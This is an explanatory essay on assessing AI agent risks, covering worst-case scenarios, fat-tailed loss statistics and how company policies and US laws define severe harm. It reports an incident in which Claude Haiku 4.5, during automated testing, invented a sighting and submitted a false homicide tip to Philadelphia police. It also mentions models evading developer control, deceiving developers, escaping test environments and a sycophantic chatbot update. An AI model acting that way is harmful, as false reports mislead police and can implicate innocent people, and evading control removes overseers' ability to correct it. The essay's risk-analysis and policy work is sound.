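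The Inquiry recommended moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios towards a wider range, with more analysis of prevention and of combined risks. It also wanted "red teams", people from outside the planning process who challenge its assumptions. The government had already stopped tying its pandemic scenario to influenza in the 2023 register. Since the Inquiry reported, ministers have committed to planning for diseases that spread in several ways, including by touch, through food and water, and by insects. Officials now update the underlying risk assessment continually instead of on a fixed cycle. But the register published in January 2025 still gives a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk.

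### A false tip to the police

An incident Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how these exclusions can apply to an AI agent. On 18 July, the company was running an automated test in which one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

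Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page did not describe a suspect. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The harm was small. Police confirmed that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) likewise describes the real-world impact of this and its other cases as minimal. But a tip that reached detectives could have wasted their time, and one that described a real person could have made an innocent person a suspect.

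Probably no assessor would have listed this exact event in advance. Assessors looking for a precedent would probably not have found an AI model that had volunteered false evidence in a murder case. They might also have expected a dangerous agent to have some reason to deceive, but Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone.

Several things also had to go wrong together. The test had to land on a sensitive page, Claude had to invent a sighting, and the software had to let it submit the form without review. None of these is unusual for an agent that makes up tasks on random websites, and each run was another chance for them to coincide.

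Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions. Anthropic had clearly thought about what a browsing agent could do wrong, but it did not prohibit submitting forms in general. It did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The police website's handling of spam was the safeguard that worked, and Anthropic did not control it.

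Even if nobody could have predicted the murder case, an assessor could have foreseen this type of failure. People have used automated programs to fill web forms with junk for decades. An assessor who followed the method's first step and listed what the browsing tool could do at its maximum scope would have included "submits any public form". The assessor could then have asked which forms would be worst to submit falsely, and police tip lines are an obvious answer. An assessor can defend against this type of failure by blocking form submissions.

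*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report on four unintended behaviours during Claude evaluations, explains that clearer boundaries in the instructions might have prevented some of these failures. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic wants several layers of defence, including further training and automated checks.

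### Keeping the filter and recording what it removes

Although the filter removes so much, planning for every conceivable outcome instead would not work, as Brookhaven's 1957 study shows. The study assumed that both emergency cooling and containment had failed, and on that assumption a plant with excellent safeguards does as badly as one with poor safeguards. The estimate could therefore show what was at stake, but it could not help anyone choose between designs.

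Agents would pose the same problem. If assessors had to assume that every limit fails, the refund agent would belong in the same tier as an agent with unrestricted access to the company's bank account, and the retailer's $50 cap would not lower its agent's tier. Assessors need some way to filter outcomes if tiers are to guide anyone.

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed in 1967 to replace the line between credible and incredible accidents with a sliding limit. Regulators would consider a whole range of accidents, and the worse an accident's consequences, the lower the rate they would allow. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it requires estimates of probability. General Electric's estimate shows how wrong these can be even for equipment that engineers understand well, and estimates for a new AI agent would be even less reliable.

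A more modest change is to keep the filter but write down what it removes. The tier would still depend on the realistic worst outcome. Alongside it, the assessor would record each serious scenario they rejected, the assumption that justified rejecting it, and what would make them reconsider. For the refund agent, the record might begin like this:

| Rejected scenario | Reason | Assumption to test | What reopens the decision |
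|---|---|---|---|
| A fraud ring finds wording that makes the agent approve any claim | No precedent | The wording would be hard to find | A similar attack on another company |
| The agent pays $5,000 in one refund | A safeguard would have to fail | The agent cannot change or avoid the $50 cap | Any change to the payment software |
| A faulty model update arrives while the accounts department is closed for five days | Two events would have to coincide | Nobody installs updates before a holiday | An update scheduled close to one |

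The scenario in the third row could cost up to $50 million, by the earlier estimate for a flaw that affects every refund for five days. The retailer could avoid it at almost no cost by banning updates in the week before a holiday. An assessor who deleted the scenario as unlikely would probably have missed this, so recording a rejected scenario can be useful even if nobody changes the tier.

Such a record could become too long to read because there are so many combinations of faults. Organising it by assumption would help, because one assumption often justifies many exclusions. In Anthropic's security tests, almost every scenario with an outside victim depended on the belief that Claude had no internet access. Engineers could have tested that belief before each run by trying to reach an outside website from the test environment. Similarly, a reviewer who saw the two valves at Three Mile Island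 side by side might have noticed that each exclusion relied on the other valve.

Lawyers may object that a written list of rejected dangers would help anyone who later sues the company. That risk discourages candour and could lead assessors to record only trivial scenarios. But a failure may be reasonably foreseeable whether or not the company wrote it down, and a record of a sensible decision can help the company defend that decision. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring every company to keep such a record, so that having one would not look like an admission.

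A more serious worry is that nobody would act on the record. The Reactor Safety Study described small leaks and operator error more than three years before Three Mile Island. Britain's risk register included new infectious diseases, and the country had rehearsed an outbreak of one. Yet the people responsible for training or planning changed too little in response. A review therefore needs a date, a named person with the authority to change the controls, and someone from outside the team, as the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended. It should also happen whenever a near miss contradicts an assumption. The Davis-Besse leak would have triggered such a review 18 months before Three Mile Island.

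No record can include a scenario that nobody imagined. Reviewers with different experience will think of some that the first assessor missed, and incidents at other companies will reveal more. For the rest, an organisation has to rely on limits that don't depend on anyone having listed the scenario. After finding the false tip and the other cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That stops an agent in those tests from submitting any form on a real website, including forms no assessor has thought about. It also meant that Anthropic had to move some evaluations offline and stop running others.

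## Why rare extreme losses defeat worst-case estimates

The share of expected harm that comes from rejected scenarios depends on the tail of the loss distribution, meaning how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A record of those scenarios does not show that share.

### Two agents with the same average loss

Suppose two companies each run an AI agent that sometimes causes a costly incident, and the average incident costs $60,000 at both. At the first company, losses follow an exponential distribution. The chance that a loss exceeds *x* dollars is

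$$P(X > x) = e^{-x/60{,}000}$$

Every extra $60,000 divides the chance by about 2.7, so very large losses soon become almost impossible. This is a thin tail.

At the second company, losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10,000:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{10{,}000}{x}\right)^{1.2}$$

Here, doubling the loss divides the chance by about 2.3, however large the loss already is, so a $20 million loss is nearly half as likely as a $10 million one. This slow decline in probability is called a fat tail. The 1.2 is the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail.

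The mean of a Pareto distribution with exponent α above 1 is α/(α − 1) times its minimum. With an exponent of 1.2, the mean is six times the minimum, so a minimum loss of $10,000 gives a mean of $60,000. If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses never settles because a large enough loss eventually pushes it up again.

An assessor might define the realistic worst outcome as the loss that only one incident in 100 exceeds, known as the 99th percentile. Setting each probability to 0.01 and solving for *x* gives

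$$x_{\text{exponential}} = 60{,}000 \times \ln 100 \approx 276{,}000$$

$$x_{\text{Pareto}} = 10{,}000 \times 100^{1/1.2} \approx 464{,}000$$

The assessor also needs to know how bad the losses beyond that point are. An exponential tail has the same shape from any starting point, so losses beyond $276,000 average $60,000 above that threshold, or $336,000. Pareto losses beyond any point follow another Pareto distribution with that point as its minimum, so losses beyond $464,000 average six times that threshold, or about $2.8 million.

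One incident in 100 falls beyond the 99th percentile, so these losses contribute 0.01 × $336,000, or $3,360, to the first company's average of $60,000. At the second company, they contribute about $27,850.

| | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Median loss | $42,000 | $18,000 |
| 99th percentile | $276,000 | $464,000 |
| Average loss beyond the 99th percentile | $336,000 | $2.8 million |
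| Share of expected loss beyond the 99th percentile | 6% | 46% |
| Chance that a loss exceeds $1 million | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 250 |

The Pareto agent looks harmless most of the time. Its median loss is less than half the other agent's, and about 88% of its losses are below its own average. An auditor who compared a few dozen incidents from each company would probably conclude that the Pareto agent caused smaller losses. The agents' 99th percentile losses are also close enough that both agents might fall in the same tier, although their losses beyond that point differ by a factor of eight.

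### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Bank regulators have dealt with the same problem. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, an international standard for banks, defines two measures of loss. Value at risk is the worst loss expected over a set period at a chosen confidence level, so the 99% value at risk in the example is the 99th percentile. Expected shortfall is the average of all losses that exceed the value at risk.

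The realistic worst outcome resembles value at risk, except that assessors rarely state a confidence level. Both are single points on the loss distribution and don't measure the size of losses beyond them. If every loss beyond the 99th percentile became ten times larger, value at risk at that level would stay the same, while expected shortfall, the average loss beyond that percentile, would rise tenfold. The Basel Committee (2016) replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its market risk rules so that banks would account for the tail.

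Expected shortfall measures the right thing, but it takes a lot of data to estimate and may be impossible to calculate for a new technology, so an organisation that deploys agents cannot simply copy the banks. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) shows that for Pareto losses, *N* observations do not generally support reliable estimates for events much rarer than one in *N*. A company with 200 recorded incidents therefore knows little about its one-in-10,000 incident. If the tail exponent is 1 or less, the expected shortfall is infinite at every confidence level.

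### The largest loss so far

Assessors often start from the worst incident on record. After *n* independent losses, the chance that the next one sets a new record is about 1/*n*, whether the tail is fat or thin. The tail does affect how far the new record exceeds the old one. With the exponential distribution, the average gap is $60,000. With the Pareto distribution, a new record is on average six times the old one, although half of new records are less than 1.8 times as large. Knight Capital's two trading losses show how large such a jump can be.

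*Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, uses records as a quick test for them. A new 100-metre sprint record is usually close to the old one, which suggests a thin tail. By the same test, hurricane intensity looks thin-tailed but hurricane damage does not. Patricia, the most intense hurricane on record, had a central pressure only about 1% lower than the previous record holder. But the second most damaging US hurricane since 1980 cost 44% more than the third, after adjustment for growth in what lay in its path. A forecaster could use past intensity as a rough guide to future intensity and still be badly wrong about damage.

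Part of the mean loss also comes from losses larger than any observed so far. Taleb (2020) derives the size of this share in *What You See and What You Don't See*. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, the formula gives about 43% after 100 losses, compared with about 5% for an exponential distribution. The share shrinks slowly with more data, and the company would need roughly 640,000 losses to bring it below 10%.

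### Which losses have fat tails

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates of tail exponents. Many are below 1.

| Type of loss | Estimated tail exponent |
|---|---|
| Banks' operational losses, in eight lines of business | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Fraud detected in firms | 0.65 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
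| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada | 0.85 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |

Operational losses come from events such as fraud, staff errors and system failures, so they are a reasonable comparison for an agent that handles money. Six of the eight estimates for banks were below 1, but only two were clearly below it once the researchers allowed for sampling error.

Although no company can lose an infinite amount, Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, because the average observed loss keeps growing as more losses are recorded. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) agrees about the fit but adds that nobody can be sure such a model produced a real dataset.

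Cyber incidents have the most evidence and are probably the closest comparison for AI agents. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of people whose personal data each breach exposed. The result was the same for organisations of different types and sizes. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found exponents mostly below 1 for financial losses from 2008 to 2020 and warned that this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

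Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, are more optimistic. They used an AI model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. They used the number of victims as a stand-in for financial loss and found that events ten times as large are about 5.5 times rarer, an exponent of 0.74. Extrapolating from this, they expect a loss of about $200 billion once every 206 years on average. They consider this insurable because two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more.

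Henderson and colleagues expect a $2 billion event every 4.2 years, which averages about $0.5 billion a year. They expect a $200 billion event every 206 years, or about $1 billion a year, and a $2 trillion event every 906 years, or about $2.2 billion a year. The rarest events therefore contribute the most to the average, but the researchers know the least about them. When they repeated the estimate on resampled data, the standard deviation of the 206-year figure was 621 years. They also could not rule out a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve and the most extreme events are rarer.

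### The dispute over pandemics

The same disagreement arose over pandemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Their estimate implies a tail exponent of about 0.62.

A disease cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true average death toll has to be finite. Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as an upper limit. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a historical average of 13.9 million. On this estimate, planners who relied on history alone would understate the average toll of a large epidemic by almost a third.

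Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits them well. A power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution, adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics. The power law's exponent also kept rising as Corral left out more of the smaller epidemics, which is expected if the true distribution is lognormal. Cirillo and Taleb's margin of error allows exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7, so their data do not settle whether the mean would be finite without the population limit.

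This dispute has limited importance for planning, because under either model a planner who ignored the deadliest 1% of epidemics would ignore most of the expected deaths. Even if deaths followed Corral's lognormal distribution, up to a limit of 7.7 billion, those epidemics would account for roughly four-fifths of the expected total.

### Steady losses and growing losses

A simple model shows how fat tails can arise. Suppose an agent's failure costs $50,000 an hour until someone stops it, which takes 72 minutes on average. If the chance of stopping it is the same every minute, the losses follow the exponential distribution above, with a mean of $60,000.

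Now suppose the damage starts at $10,000 and doubles every hour. With the same average of 72 minutes, the losses follow the Pareto distribution above, because a delay that merely adds to a steady loss multiplies a growing one. The tail exponent depends on how fast people respond compared with how fast the damage grows:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\ln 2 \times \text{average hours to stop}}$$

If the average response slows from 72 to 87 minutes, the mean steady loss rises from $60,000 to about $72,000. The tail exponent of the growing loss falls to 1, so its mean becomes infinite. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) describes the same pattern in pandemics, where the number of deaths has a fat tail even though the growth rate has a thin one.

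The refund agent resembles the steady case, because it issues about the same number of refunds each day. Malicious code that copies itself resembles the growing case, and a false report that other agents repeat and build on may too. The model probably exaggerates the danger of growing failures, because people tend to notice a big failure sooner than a small one, and a response that speeds up as the damage grows makes the tail thinner. Henderson and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, a destructive computer worm. As news of it spread, companies that it had not yet reached switched off their computers.

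### The unknown tail of AI losses

The 2025 and 2026 studies of AI incidents that come closest to measuring the tail do not estimate an exponent for harm. *RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law with an exponent of about 2.5 to the number of news reports on each incident, but this measures publicity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses an incident database that rates severity on an ordered scale. Such ratings can show that one incident was worse than another but not how many times worse, which a tail estimate requires.

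Severe cases are also scarce. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined data on self-driving vehicles in which 96% of incidents were rated negligible or minor, and only three were rated "substantial". A short record would look much the same whether the tail was thin or fat.

Insurers would benefit from a good estimate, but research on insuring agents does not offer one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses past cyber incidents to check its categories of loss but does not estimate how often agents will cause claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites signs that losses are growing, from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to recent wrongful death lawsuits. Its warning that the distribution of losses could become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control extreme risks is a forecast rather than a measurement.

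*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes borrowing a distribution from an older technology. For a warehouse robot, an analyst would start with data on conventional machines and add a small probability of extreme failure. Experts would use their judgment to set that probability and decide how fat the tail is. This makes the assumptions visible, but the result can be no better than the experts' guesses.

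The shape of the tail of AI losses is therefore unknown. Different AI systems probably have different tails, since a refund agent and a model that can attack software fail in very different ways.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that uncertainty about the tail of a probability distribution can be enough to make the tail fat. He called this result a "dismal theorem".

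The argument assumes that the logarithm of future consumption, *C*, measured as a share of today's, follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. If economists knew the curve's width, they would calculate that disasters are extremely rare. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and it might be larger than they think. Averaging over the possible widths turns the bell curve into Student's *t* distribution, whose tails follow a power law. This happens with any finite number of observations.

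The other ingredient is that an extra dollar is worth more to someone who is poor. In a standard economic model, its value is proportional to

$$C^{-\eta}$$

where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a person whose consumption has halved, and the value rises towards infinity as consumption approaches zero. As disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises. The expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and taken literally, society should give up almost everything it has to protect the future.

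Weitzman did not take this literally. He set a floor under consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person and η is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. Nobody knows the right value, and under the theorem the result grows without limit as the value rises. He concluded that cost-benefit analysis of an open-ended catastrophe can depend mostly on a number that economists cannot measure.

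The first half of the argument applies to any new technology with a short record. An assessor who has seen a few hundred ordinary incidents may be right that the underlying tail is thin, but cannot be sure how thin. That uncertainty should raise their estimate of extreme losses.

### Replies to Weitzman

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the tail may be fat but rejects the assumption that an extra dollar can be infinitely valuable. Even to someone close to starvation, its value is only very large, and if that value has a limit, its expected value is finite. With such a limit, a thin tail can even justify more spending than a fat one.

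Pindyck compares an exponential and a Pareto distribution of global warming that both give about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. In his simple model, 10°C of warming cuts consumption by 91%. If the value of an extra dollar stops rising beyond 10°C, its expected value is about 13 times today's under either distribution, so the Pareto distribution's fat tail hardly matters.

But this depends on where the limit is. If the value keeps rising until consumption has fallen by 98%, the exponential result is still about 13, while the Pareto result is about 39. Weitzman had anticipated this reply and argued that removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on an arbitrary limit.

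Other replies question whether the theorem applies to real choices. Nordhaus (2010) argued that it holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. According to Conte and Kelly, he later added that society could change course if temperatures began to rise unusually fast. They also describe an argument by the economist Larry Karp that if society can be sure of passing some consumption on to the future, future generations can't be destitute, and giving up more than half of today's consumption would never make sense.

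These replies refute the conclusion that society should spend almost everything on prevention. They do less to support worst-case estimates, because an assessor who knows only that losses have some very high limit still does not know the expected loss. For a Pareto loss with a $10,000 minimum and an exponent of 0.7, in line with the cyber estimates, the mean is about $109,000 if losses are capped at $1 million, $241,000 if they are capped at $10 million, and $505,000 if they are capped at $100 million.

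A rough estimate is sometimes enough to choose a policy. Conte and Kelly point out that eliminating carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of world output in one leading model. If an analysis with realistic limits shows that society should pay at least that much, it leads to the same recommendation as the dismal theorem. Similarly, an AI company could adopt its strongest safeguard without settling how bad the worst outcome might be, if even a cautious estimate of the harm exceeds the safeguard's cost.

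### A cap compared with a forecast

Weitzman allowed one exception, for cases where we have strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited. Most people cannot get such knowledge about the climate, but the best defense of tiers is that a company can often create it for an AI agent by enforcing a cap.

Suppose the second company, with the Pareto losses, enforces a cap so that any incident that would have cost more than $1 million costs exactly $1 million. For a minimum loss *L*, a cap *c* and an exponent α, the mean becomes

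$$L + \frac{L}{\alpha-1}\left[1-\left(\frac{L}{c}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right] = 10{,}000 + 50{,}000\,(1-0.01^{0.2}) \approx 40{,}000$$

The cap removes a third of the expected loss, although it affects only one incident in 250.

Suppose an assessor at the same company declares losses above $1 million unrealistic and leaves them out. The estimated mean falls to about $36,000, which looks even better than the capped company's result, but the assessor's company still loses an average of $60,000 per incident.

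A cap also makes it less important to know the shape of the tail. With a $1 million cap, the mean is about $40,000 if the exponent is 1.2 and $109,000 if it is 0.7. For the exponential agent, the cap changes the mean by less than a cent. The company still doesn't know which of these it faces, but it knows that no incident can cost more than $1 million and can choose a tier on that basis.

The cap has to hold in large incidents. If it fails in one in ten of them, at random, the Pareto mean is still only about $42,000. But the failures won't be random if an attacker is looking for ways around the cap. And if the Pareto exponent is below 1 and nothing else limits the loss, even a one-in-a-million chance that the cap fails makes the mean infinite. An instruction to the agent not to spend more than $1 million is therefore closer to a forecast than to a cap, because it relies on a prediction that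 the agent will obey.

A cap on each loss can also leave the total loss uncapped. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) gives the example of reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers. Each contract has a maximum payment, but a reinsurer may sell many contracts that cover the same risk, and one disaster can trigger them all. The retailer's $50 limit likewise caps each refund but not the total.

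### Which AI harms can be capped

A company can cap harm when the damage depends on something it controls and can count. Payments are the clearest case, because software can block payments beyond a set total. A company can also cap the harm from deleted data by keeping independent backups.

Some harms involve hardly anything that can be counted, and others depend on what people outside the company do next. A company can limit how many customer records an agent may read, but once a record leaks, no setting limits how many people copy it or what they do with it.

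| Harm | What the company can cap | What remains without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| False refunds and other payments | The amount of each payment and the total | Very little |
| Deleted data | The work lost since the last independent backup | The cost of disruption while staff restore the data |
| Leaked customer records | The number of records the agent can read | What others do with the copies |
| Harmful emails | The number of messages and recipients | What a recipient does after reading one |
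| An agent that attacks other companies | The systems it can reach, while its isolation holds | Damage after it escapes |
| Theft of a powerful model | The speed at which data can leave the company's servers | Every later use of the stolen copy |
| Help with making a biological weapon | Almost nothing once a user has the key information | Deaths if someone releases the weapon |

When one party's losses are capped, the rest of the harm may simply fall on others. Taleb and Cirillo note that a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. That protects its shareholders, but the people it harms can lose far more than the firm could ever pay them. An assessor who counts only the firm's own losses would treat bankruptcy as the worst outcome of a pandemic.

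For harms in the last two rows of the table, the main option is to make the first failure less likely by guarding the model more heavily, blocking dangerous answers or not releasing the model. The natural limits on these harms, such as the size of the world's population, are too high to help anyone choose between safeguards. A company that wants to sort these harms into tiers has to rely on a forecast, with no enforced maximum or long enough record to check it against.

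## How company policies and laws define severe harm

Nobody can put an upper limit on how many people a biological weapon could kill or how a stolen model could later be used. For harms like these, AI companies and lawmakers start from a severity line, the amount of harm above which a policy or law counts an outcome as severe or catastrophic. The strictest safeguards and legal duties apply to risks above the line, and other rules cover the rest.

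The lines differ in more than their numbers. Three invented outcomes make the differences easier to see:

- A single cyberattack, carried out with a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models), costs its victims $2 billion.
- A popular chatbot contributes to 10,000 deaths in a year by giving bad advice about medicines, symptoms or suicidal feelings. Each death follows a separate conversation.
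- Over twenty years, governments and companies hand so many decisions to AI that people can no longer take them back in practice. Nobody dies and nothing is destroyed.

### OpenAI's line and its five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the "death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms. This reasoning applies the earlier argument about limited attention to whole models.

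Hundreds of billions means at least $200 billion, or 100 times the cost of the cyberattack in the example. If losses have a fat tail, a good deal of harm lies below a line that high. Suppose cyber losses follow the tail that Henderson and colleagues estimated from insurance claims, with an exponent of 0.74. The expected loss from events costing between *a* and *b* is then proportional to

$$b^{0.26} - a^{0.26}$$

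On that estimate, events costing $1 billion to $200 billion account for about 48% of the expected loss from all events costing $1 billion to $2 trillion. A high threshold would probably leave less than that share unaddressed, because safeguards against the largest attacks would also stop many smaller ones.

Severity is one of five criteria. OpenAI tracks a type of capability, which means testing its major models for it and preparing safeguards in advance, only if the risk meets all five:

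- **Plausible:** someone can describe a chain of causes that leads from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario crosses the severity line.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. A change in the scale, the cost or the kind of attacker is enough, so a chemical attack counts as new if a novice can now carry it out.
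- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three types of capability currently pass: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. (How OpenAI decides that a model has too much of one is a matter for the next section.)

A risk can be excluded for failing any one of the criteria. "Measurable" is the oddest criterion because it depends on the state of testing, not on the harm. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities and made them a subject for research. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers such as access to fissile material remain. Those barriers are a good reason to worry less, but the difficulty of testing is not, because a nuclear attack could easily cross the severity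 threshold whether or not OpenAI can measure a model's contribution to it.

The last criterion matters most for compounding harm, because a slow harm must be irremediable to meet it. It is hard to say whether the 10,000 deaths would count as irremediable. The deaths would be permanent, but OpenAI could remedy the problem at any time by correcting the chatbot.

OpenAI's framework accounts for some accumulated harm. One of the cybersecurity risks it describes is a model that greatly increases the volume of existing attacks, which would matter even if no single attack were severe. So OpenAI is willing to add up harm across many events when a capability it already tracks causes them.

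### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

An earlier version of the framework also tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, explaining that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria and that many need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI still bars people from using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

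There is some case for not basing release decisions on persuasion tests. A laboratory test can show that a model changes people's minds about a policy, but not what happens to an election when millions of people use the model and its competitors. A company that could not say which test result should stop a release would gain little from running the test.

But OpenAI chose the definition that persuasion fails to meet. A definition that counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses excludes damage to democratic government, however large, so persuasion's exclusion does not show that it matters less. Rules against misuse also do little to protect a user who follows them and is misled. Ten days after OpenAI published the revision, it finished releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and none of the three tracked categories required a test for sycophancy. The old persuasion category might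 not have caught the problem either, because a persuasion test measures whether a model can change people's beliefs, and this model tended to endorse the beliefs they already had.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy written to meet the company's legal obligations. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" among four types of systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory. It has set capability tiers for the other three types but not for manipulation, which it still thinks is better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand.

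### Anthropic's plain meaning

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets no general numerical threshold. Separate compliance documents cover laws that set specific thresholds, and Anthropic addresses lesser harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

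This definition can include a slow catastrophe that kills nobody, which OpenAI's severity line cannot, but it is much harder to check. Two people at Anthropic could disagree about whether 100,000 deaths would be catastrophic, and an outsider could not show that either had misread the policy. The policy gives one concrete comparison, in its entry on novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers events with consequences at least as severe as those of Covid-19. If Anthropic applied that standard to other harms, its line would be well above OpenAI's.

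### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a far lower threshold and attaches more conditions. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. In either case, the harm must arise "from a single incident".

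The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, these are helping to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without "meaningful human oversight", and evading its developer's control. The law excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

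Under this list, the $2 billion cyberattack counts if the model attacked on its own, but probably not if a criminal gang directed the model at every step. In that case a person was overseeing the model, and the weapons on the list do not include software.

According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft set a higher threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but allowed them to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If a group used a model to plan ten linked attacks that killed 20 people each, a prosecutor could have called them one scheme with 200 deaths under that draft. Under the final wording, a developer could argue that they were ten incidents, each below the threshold.

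New York has moved towards California's definition. When the governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, its threshold for severe harm was 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment signed in March 2026 aligned some key definitions with California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's, with a few important differences. Those differences probably don't include the definition of catastrophic risk, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the recent state laws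 as broadly agreeing on it.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, copies most of California's definition, including the single-incident wording. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, so an attack directed by a person could count if the model gave help that was not publicly available. Under the bill, property may be intangible, but a fall in share value does not count. None of its 22 definitions explains what a single incident is.

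The bill would have independent organisations assess whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the probability and magnitude of each. That is close to the expected-harm approach that some experts prefer to worst-case rules, but the bill allows benefits to be added up across separate conversations and does not do the same for deaths. If a chatbot saves each of 100 million people an hour a year, all 100 million hours can count as a benefit, even if the chatbot also contributes to 10,000 deaths in separate conversations, none of which counts as a catastrophic risk.

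The bill also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The commentary interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in without anyone showing $1 billion in damage. But the commentary objects that the government could still act only on large events.

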